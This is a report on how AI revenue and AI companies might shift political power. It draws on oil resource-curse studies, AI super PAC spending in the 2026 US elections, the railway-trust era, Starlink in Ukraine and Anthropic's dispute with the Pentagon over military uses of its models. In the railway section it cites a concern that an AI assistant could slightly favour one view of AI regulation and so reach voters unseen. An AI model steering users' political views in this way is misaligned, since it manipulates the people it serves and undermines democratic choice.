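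Ross drew three explanations from earlier research for why oil might keep a country undemocratic. The "rentier effect" is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, so that fewer people demand a say in how the state spends them. Rulers can also use the money to buy support with jobs and favours, and to keep businesses and civic groups from becoming independent. The "repression effect" is that oil pays for soldiers and police. The "modernisation effect", which doesn't involve the government, is that growth from oil may do less than ordinary economic growth to move people into skilled jobs and give them more schooling. Skilled work and schooling make people better at organising and harder to ignore.

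Case studies offer some support for the argument about taxes. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s after a decline in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation had ever led to demands for democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not produced parliaments.

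### Ross's test

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic) and estimated how the score depended on conditions five years earlier:

democracy now = a + b × oil exports + c × mineral exports + d × income + e × earlier democracy + other factors

He measured exports as a percentage of GDP and used the logarithm of income per person. The other factors included the Muslim share of the population and whether a country was one of the rich Western states. A negative b means oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

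Ross's estimate of b was clearly negative. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports came to about 45% of GDP, lost roughly a point and a half on the ten-point scale. The pattern held outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm goods did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

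Oil did more damage in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. With an income of $800 per person, the country would lose 0.93 points over five years, even after allowing for the benefits of being richer. With an income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16.

Ross's evidence on the three explanations was weaker, and he called it suggestive. He added a measure of each to the equation and checked whether oil's estimated effect shrank, as it should if oil worked through that route. Adding taxes reduced it by 17%, government spending by 7% and military spending by 6%, so each left most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. Countries with more industrial workers were more democratic, but he found only weak evidence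 that oil kept people out of such jobs. Schooling made no clear difference.

### Following countries over time

Comparing countries with one another can't fully isolate the effect of oil, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in too many other ways to account for them all. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself before and after its oil income changes. Ross tried a version of this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

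Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their study on such comparisons, with data going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. Only eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

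Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that Haber and Menaldo had left out a control group. Suppose oil states gain 10 points on a hundred-point democracy scale over 30 years, while similar states without oil gain 30. Anyone who looks only at the oil states will think oil did no harm. In the real data, both groups became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the countries without oil moved further and faster.

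They also objected to treating two centuries as a single period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Those countries' governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

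Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference was fivefold when they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers. The post-1980 effect remained when they compared each country with itself over time.

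This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, though Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove the nationalisations caused the change. They also estimate a modest effect, with oil explaining at most about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984. There are regional exceptions too. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

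Ross (2013) later reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Andersen and Ross add that, on average, oil has no effect on countries that are already democracies. Drago and Laine need a stronger claim, because they warn that democracies, too, could stop serving their citizens.

### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

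When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. The state saved much of the oil money in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions. Teodoro Obiang has ruled it since the 1970s, and a small circle around him controls the oil money. The state barely exists outside the security services. Most people are still extremely poor, and in 2010 infant mortality was 109 per thousand births, above the already high average for sub-Saharan Africa.

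The contrast suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can keep it under public control. But Norway was also much richer to begin with, and by Ross's estimates that alone would have protected it from most of the harm. Drago and Laine cite better evidence for the role of institutions, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not.

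Norway also still needs its taxpayers, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue. So we can't infer from Norway what a democracy would do if it didn't need to tax its people.

Oman received about as much resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly over $8,000 a year, and it too had a single ruler for decades. But Sultan Qaboos expanded public services so quickly that child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Omanis still did not gain the power to choose their government. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that rulers in oil states pay for welfare when they fear a revolt.

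### What carries over to AI

AI revenue would meet only part of Beblawi's definition. As with oil, few people would work to produce it. But many customers would be domestic, and their money would go to companies before any of it reached the state. Oil companies also kept most of the rent before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of a resource curse in that period. The experience of oil states since then is therefore most relevant to a government that nationalises its AI companies or taxes away most of their profits. If the companies keep the money, their political influence is the greater worry.

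Ross's result on taxes is also hard to apply. His measure combines taxes on workers' incomes with taxes on company profits, so it can't show whether it matters who pays. A government funded entirely by taxes on AI companies would have counted as an ordinary tax-raising state.

The largest difference between oil and AI as sources of revenue is that an oilfield can't leave the country. A government could take 98% of the profit from its oil and still have the oil, while an AI company can move its headquarters and profits abroad and, with more difficulty, its data centres. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year and its government wants 60% in tax. Another country offers a rate of 20%, and moving would cost the company the equivalent of $10 billion a year. The company would keep $70 billion a year by moving, so its government has to cut the rate to 30% or less to make staying at least as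 profitable. The government can then collect at most half of what it wanted, and only as long as the company is willing to stay.

A government that depended on AI companies would probably have less money than an oil monarchy for buying off or repressing its citizens, but the companies would have more power over it. Similarly, in Critch's story, countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies. A large country could resist this pressure better than a small one because it could forbid companies to move their most advanced technology abroad.

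Citizens of a democracy would also keep the vote. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Most pensioners no longer work, but many vote, and rich democracies already spend heavily on them. This seriously weakens the claim that governments care about people mainly for their taxes.

Drago and Laine would answer that the vote itself rests on the state's need for people. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues trace how technology has shaped political power since ancient times. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have weapons made of it, and power became concentrated among them. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and once mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and inequality fell.

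If the state no longer needed people, strikes would lose their force, as 80,000 Hours also argues. Citizens would then have a say only as long as courts, officials and whoever controlled the machines kept respecting election results. We can't tell from oil states whether that would be enough, because even the richest have needed people to keep order. The danger to democracies may therefore be greater than oil states suggest, but the evidence that voters could keep their influence is at least as good as the evidence that they would lose it.

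### How dependent governments are now

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on company profits. AI companies can account for only part of that, because it includes every kind of company. Saudi Arabia, by comparison, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

If other revenue stayed the same, taxes on company profits would have to grow 3.3-fold to reach 30% of government revenue, which is oil's share in Norway. To reach 75%, they would have to grow 23-fold, or about 12-fold if all other revenue had fallen by half. A collapse in taxes on wages and spending would therefore make governments depend on taxes on profits much sooner than growth in AI profits alone would.

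In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned in the country), according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the share for the full year is also below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point that shifts from pay to other income is worth about $330 billion a year.

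The labour share in nonfarm business fell from a record low in the second quarter to 52.7% in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.4%, so most of the gain did not go to workers.

As with the earlier decline, AI probably explains little of this. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers and that there was even evidence of it adding jobs. He also saw signs of AI replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors, and Drago and Laine expect the process to start with such workers. Barr thought that how widely the gains spread would depend heavily on competition among AI companies.

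Phillips reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last five years. This finding is mainly about what they can demand from employers. Their leverage over the state is stronger, because a government can hardly ignore the people who earn half of the country's income and pay tax on it.

### Proposed remedies

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. In the short term, developers would build AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Later, everyone would have an AI system that worked for them personally. This would be difficult because, by their own account of hiring, competition would push companies to automate fully once that was cheaper.

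Personal AI systems might not earn their owners much either. Davidson's argument that competition between copies could push AI wages down to running costs would apply to them too. Drago also has a commercial interest in this remedy. He co-founded Workshop Labs, and he discussed the company's privacy-preserving approach to AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

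A government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily could fall behind one that didn't. A public fund like Norway's could partly avoid this problem, because it can own shares in AI companies wherever they are based and would still receive its part of the profits if they moved. At a 3% return, a fund the size of Norway's, with $300,000 per person, would yield $9,000 per person a year. But the fund would have to buy the shares before they became too expensive, and citizens would still depend on the government to pay them.

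Oman's experience suggests that people might also protect themselves by threatening to revolt. Drago and Laine think this would work badly. A government that made concessions could return to repression later, since it would still have no economic need for its people. It could also use AI to detect opposition early and cheap drones to defeat an uprising.

They would also protect society against AI attacks and accidents, because fear of such disasters gives governments a reason to centralize control of AI. Such protection could remove one argument for concentrating power, but a single serious failure might bring it back.

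Drago and Laine's remaining proposal is to strengthen democratic institutions before the revenue arrives, and the oil evidence supports this one best. But few countries have institutions as good as Norway's were, and they note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. Norway could also write its rules before anyone had made a fortune from its oil, whereas governments would have to write rules for AI revenue when AI companies already had a great deal of money to spend on politics.

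## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

AI companies and their investors were spending heavily on American politics in 2026, before any government depended on them for revenue. By 3 November, when Americans elected a new Congress, political committees focused on AI had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats. These figures come from *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political money.

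The committees are super PACs. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may accept only limited donations, but since 2010 super PACs have been able to take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. They may not give candidates the money or coordinate their spending with them.

A candidate who wins with this help has one vote out of 535 in Congress. Blocking a law takes many more votes, and governing means deciding what officials do every day, so a group may be able to win seats but not to block laws or govern.

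### How market power could pay for its own protection

In Zingales's "Medici vicious circle", a firm could use some of its excess profit, meaning profit that competition would otherwise take away, to get a rule that keeps competitors out. The rule would then protect that profit, and the firm could spend more of it on influence.

The circle can also run down, because competitors, imitators and hostile laws wear away excess profits:

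next year's excess profit = this year's − losses to competition + political spending × yearly profit gained per dollar spent

Suppose a firm makes $10 billion in excess profit, loses a tenth of it each year and spends $100 million on politics. Each dollar of political spending must bring in $10 of yearly profit to keep the excess at $10 billion. At $5 per dollar, the excess falls to $9.5 billion, and at $20 it rises to $11 billion. AI model companies probably lose their advantage much faster than a tenth a year, since freely available models are about six months behind the best ones.

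If this circle were driving AI's political spending, the firms with the most market power would probably spend the most. Akimitsu finds far more concentration in chips and chipmaking machines than in AI models. But the main early donors to the industry's largest super PAC were investors, an OpenAI executive and a company that makes an AI browser, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Unlike a single company, investors who own parts of many AI companies gain when the whole industry does, which gives them an additional reason to pay for influence.

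### Two networks of donors

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation of AI and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

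Leading the Future passes money to one super PAC that works in Democratic races and another that works in Republican ones. Its affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, a tracker run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed $75.8 million raised by the three super PACs. The announced total also covers affiliated groups, so the public can trace only part of the money.

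The rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and has the same structure. Anthropic is its main backer, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. Anthropic's gift went to the network's nonprofit. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $20 million from Anthropic and $30 million from undisclosed sources. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

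Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of supporting rules that would benefit its own business. Even if they are right, the two networks wanted different laws, so some of their spending cancelled out. A single dominant AI company would not have had a rival's spending offset its own.

Voters often couldn't tell that AI money was behind an advertisement. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked groups had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The groups used names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. Candidates who win this way have made voters no promises about AI, so they can side with the donors without breaking any.

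### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. When he ran for Congress in New York City, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, or 42% of their spending on all the primaries.

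Bores came second in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's side lost despite having nearly twice as much money, so the race doesn't show that money decides primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

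The campaign may still have frightened other legislators. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that interest groups can influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so recorded donations understate its influence. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, enough for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores.

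Such a threat works only if politicians believe the money can hurt them, and by autumn they had less reason to believe it. Opposition to data centres and fear for jobs had made AI unpopular. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman had already told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter a distraction.

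### What the money won in November

Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts this spending at $4.8 million, and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The table lists some of the other races where White found AI money.

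| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques won the nomination but lost the seat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
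| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, then $612,000 against her from a group favouring stronger rules | Buckhout lost |

Democrats won control of Congress, and all the losing candidates in the table were Republicans. Many might have lost no matter what the AI groups did, so these results are only weak evidence that the money was useless.

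The cryptocurrency industry provides more evidence, because it used the same method in 2024 and again, with more money, in 2026. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, advertises a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White shows that this figure means little, because Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost. A group can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, although doing so may also earn their gratitude.

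The crypto industry spent $40.1 million on Ohio's 2024 Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat it opposed, lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit. When Brown ran again in 2026, the industry spent $64 million trying to keep him out, but he won. This suggests that Fairshake claimed too much credit in 2024, although Brown faced a different opponent in 2026 and the national mood had changed.

Crypto money did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million (64%) went to the winning side. Advertising probably has more effect in primaries because voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. This matters more in safe seats, where whoever wins the dominant party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress.

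### The votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

Some of the 41 measures would have helped the industry, although CNBC describes them all as restrictions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have permitted or supported data centres, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

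These votes are strong evidence that the industry can lose even where it has a lot of money at stake. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a data centre. Ohio alone had 21 such measures. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Brown had made data centres central to his campaign, calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

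Voters decide ballot measures themselves, so a company also has no legislator to win over. But if a town bans data centres, the builder may just move to the next town, and a town can't set safety rules for AI models.

### Why companies don't spend more

The sums in these elections are tiny compared with what the companies could gain or lose. By one projection, American spending on data centres will average about $1.3 trillion a year until 2032, a rate at which $79 million would cover roughly half an hour of spending.

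*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that firms would give far more if donations reliably bought policy. American campaigns cost about $3 billion in 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. The paper reviews about 40 studies of whether donations affect how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or went in the wrong direction. The paper concludes that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity, and not because they expect a return.

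The paper predates super PACs, but legal limits don't explain its findings, because most PACs at the time gave much less than the law allowed. A more serious objection is that firms can influence policy without changing a recorded vote, by persuading a committee to drop a clause or by preventing a vote. Lobbying, or paying people to press a firm's case with officials, is better suited to this than campaign advertising.

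In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) found that lobbying on energy bills in one Congress changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly. The average return was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the firms. This matches the cost-benefit condition for buying influence, since a small change in the odds can justify the expense even if a firm's lobbying fails most of the time.

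Organisations of all kinds spent about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. Meta reported spending about $24 million that year, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI's total was less than a quarter of what Leading the Future later spent against Bores.

Donating to campaigns also helps people get meetings with officials. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. In randomly selected requests, the group revealed that the attendees had donated to campaigns. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to meet them than people described only as local constituents. The experiment did not measure whether the donors changed anyone's mind.

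### Whose preferences become policy

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, looked at results instead of donations. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether the government should make a particular change, and checked whether it did so within four years. They then estimated how the chance of adoption depended on three things at once:

chance of adoption = a + b × support at middle incomes + c × support at high incomes + d × support from interest groups

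The estimated influence was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. With both in the equation, the wishes of people on middle incomes seemed to make almost no difference. Their estimate was 0.03, too close to zero to distinguish from no influence. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths of them supported.

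Critics object that people on middle and high incomes usually want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean they always moved together, so the equation gave researchers little basis for telling which group the government was following. Bashir (2015) used simulations in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* to show that the method can underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. He also pointed out that the equation explains only about 7% of the variation in which policies the government adopts.

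In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people disagreed in only 185 cases, about a tenth of the total. The affluent got their way in 53% of those cases and people on middle incomes in 47%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich nearly always win.

Gilens and Page argued that people on middle incomes might often get what they want only because richer people want it too. AI could reduce this overlap, because if most people lost their wages while owners of AI companies lived on profits, the two groups would agree less often about taxes and benefits.

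The study offers little direct evidence about such owners, because its affluent group is people at the 90th percentile of income, many of them professionals whose jobs AI could replace. Its result for interest groups is more relevant. These groups' positions hardly correlated with public opinion, so the critics' main objection doesn't apply to them, and they appeared to have substantial influence of their own.

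### From seats to laws

The crypto industry's main bill shows that it is much harder to pass a law than to elect supporters. The Clarity Act would have given crypto markets the light regulation the industry wanted, but White reports in *Issue 110* (2026) that it fell far short of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance. By then, the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on campaigns and at least $8 million on lobbying. An earlier, narrower crypto bill, the Genius Act, did pass.

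Leading the Future faces the same problem, because overriding state AI laws would also take an act of Congress. In July 2025, a month before the super PAC launched, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A company that only wants to block federal regulation has a much easier task, because it needs just 41 senators or a committee chair who never schedules the vote.

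Gilens and Page's data fit this difference. Even when four-fifths of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Money that seems weak at getting new laws passed may therefore be quite effective at preventing them. That helps AI companies only where the absence of a law suits them, not where states are already passing rules or where a builder needs a town's permission.

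A group that could stop every AI bill in Congress still wouldn't be governing, because it couldn't appoint officials, raise taxes or direct the police. Donors come closer to governing when they influence the agencies that write and enforce detailed rules. White counts the capture of two federal financial regulators among the crypto industry's successes, and Congress didn't have to vote on either agency's decisions. But a president can replace many of the officials involved, so donors may lose this influence after an election.

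### The railway age

American politics has been through a comparable investment boom before. *AI's railroad to corruption* (Zuckerman, November 2026) compares data centres with the railways. The United States spent 2.24% of GDP a year on railways between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year.

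Projected data-centre spending per year is about 60% higher than railway spending was, as a share of GDP, but the railway boom lasted much longer. Railway spending over the two decades added up to about 45% of one year's GDP, while eight years of data-centre spending at the projected rate would add up to 29%. Railways therefore remain the larger total investment, unless the AI boom continues well beyond 2032.

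Railway owners had political power because they could make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put tracks and stations. A large investment alone would not have given them that power. Zuckerman describes how industrialists then formed trusts, alliances that let them charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians not to interfere. He expects AI companies to have subtler influence because more and more people will find information through their systems. An AI assistant that slightly favoured one view of AI regulation could reach voters without campaign advertising.

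Reform took decades. Congress created a commission to regulate railways in 1887 and passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, but the commission had no effective power to set maximum rates until 1906. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, in 1911. From 1913, voters elected senators directly. Before that, state legislatures chose them, which gave railway companies a small group of people to bribe.

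Zuckerman also credits the secret ballot, investigative journalism and ballot initiatives, which let citizens put a proposed law to a vote. In 1898, South Dakota became the first state to adopt initiatives statewide. Americans created them partly to get around legislatures influenced by railways, and opponents of AI's expansion used them for several of the data-centre measures in November.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway executives wanted federal rules, partly to end price wars and partly to escape stricter state ones. Other historians dispute this, but Leading the Future's goal of a federal framework that overrides state laws resembles the strategy Kolko described. So a new federal AI law would not by itself show that the industry had lost.

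### Amodei's warning

In January, Amodei warned that a small, very rich group could steer government policy. He was describing fortunes much larger than anything AI donors spent in 2026. A thousandth of the $700 billion he attributes to Musk would be $700 million, nearly nine times what all the AI super PACs spent. The elections therefore can't show what a fortune of that size could do if its owner used more of it. Brown's victory suggests that extra advertising has limits, but the owner could also buy newspapers, fund research institutes and hire former officials.

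Amodei was also worried about influence that requires no donations. Data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, so a government that wants growth has reason to please the companies that build them. He thought this was already making technology companies reluctant to criticise the government, and the government hostile to AI regulation. The November ballots create pressure in the other direction, because politicians also need votes from people who don't want a data centre nearby.

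As a remedy, Amodei favours progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. He tells other billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, an angry public will impose a badly designed one. Rich opponents would find such a tax harder to block than most laws, because the Senate's budget rules let it change taxes by a simple majority. Opponents would need the support of about half the senators instead of 41.

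## Governments and citizens who depend on a few AI suppliers

A supplier that a government can't do without may not need to spend money on elections, because it can influence policy by threatening to withdraw its product. Two disputes provide evidence of how much control such dependence gives. In Ukraine, a satellite company's decisions about coverage affected where an army could fight. In the United States, an AI company refused to allow two military uses of its models, and the Department of Defense replaced it in about seven months.

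### Starlink in Ukraine

Few modern armies have relied on one private supplier as heavily as Ukraine's has relied on SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's Starlink, which is not an AI system, provides internet access through thousands of satellites. As Russia invaded in February 2022, a Russian cyberattack disabled many modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for help on Twitter, and SpaceX activated Starlink in Ukraine within hours.

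By mid-2023, Ukraine's army, hospitals, businesses and aid groups had about 42,000 Starlink terminals, according to The New York Times. Soldiers used them to stream video from drones, send target coordinates to artillery and talk to headquarters where phone networks had failed.

The best-known dispute concerns Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, and that this stopped a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson then accepted this version. In both accounts, a businessman decided whether Ukraine, which his own government was arming, could carry out a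 naval attack.

A second episode is disputed. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. It said at least a hundred terminals lost service, and that a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the area later that autumn, so even if Reuters is right, the order only delayed the operation.

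In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

The company's terms became more formal once governments paid for the service. In autumn 2022, SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over paying for it, at an estimated cost of nearly $400 million for the following year. Musk dropped the request after it became public, but the Pentagon signed a contract in 2023. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also licensed control of a military version, Starshield, to the US government.

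These arrangements moved some decisions from Musk to the US government, but not to Ukraine. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing for a deal on the country's minerals. Musk denied the report. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then added that he would never do so.

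Ukraine had little choice but to trust Elon Musk. Eutelsat, the main European alternative, told Reuters in April 2025 that it had fewer than a thousand terminals there. Poland, which was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, warned that it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable, but none could have taken over quickly.

Musk's refusals don't look much like profit-seeking. They earned SpaceX nothing directly, although Russia had warned that it might attack commercial satellites that helped Ukraine. So the case is better evidence that owning the dominant provider of an essential service gives someone control than that owners will use that control to make money.

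### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control.

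In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing.

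The department argued that a supplier should not restrict uses that the law allows. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called for permission in real time. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

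On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep potential saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

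Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Both allowed the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, because it would have forced many large companies to choose between Anthropic and the military. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

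### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, each with its own route for legal challenges, as A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains.

On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the government had exceeded the law, which gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government justified its three measures with only a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of them. Two days after the memo, and a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

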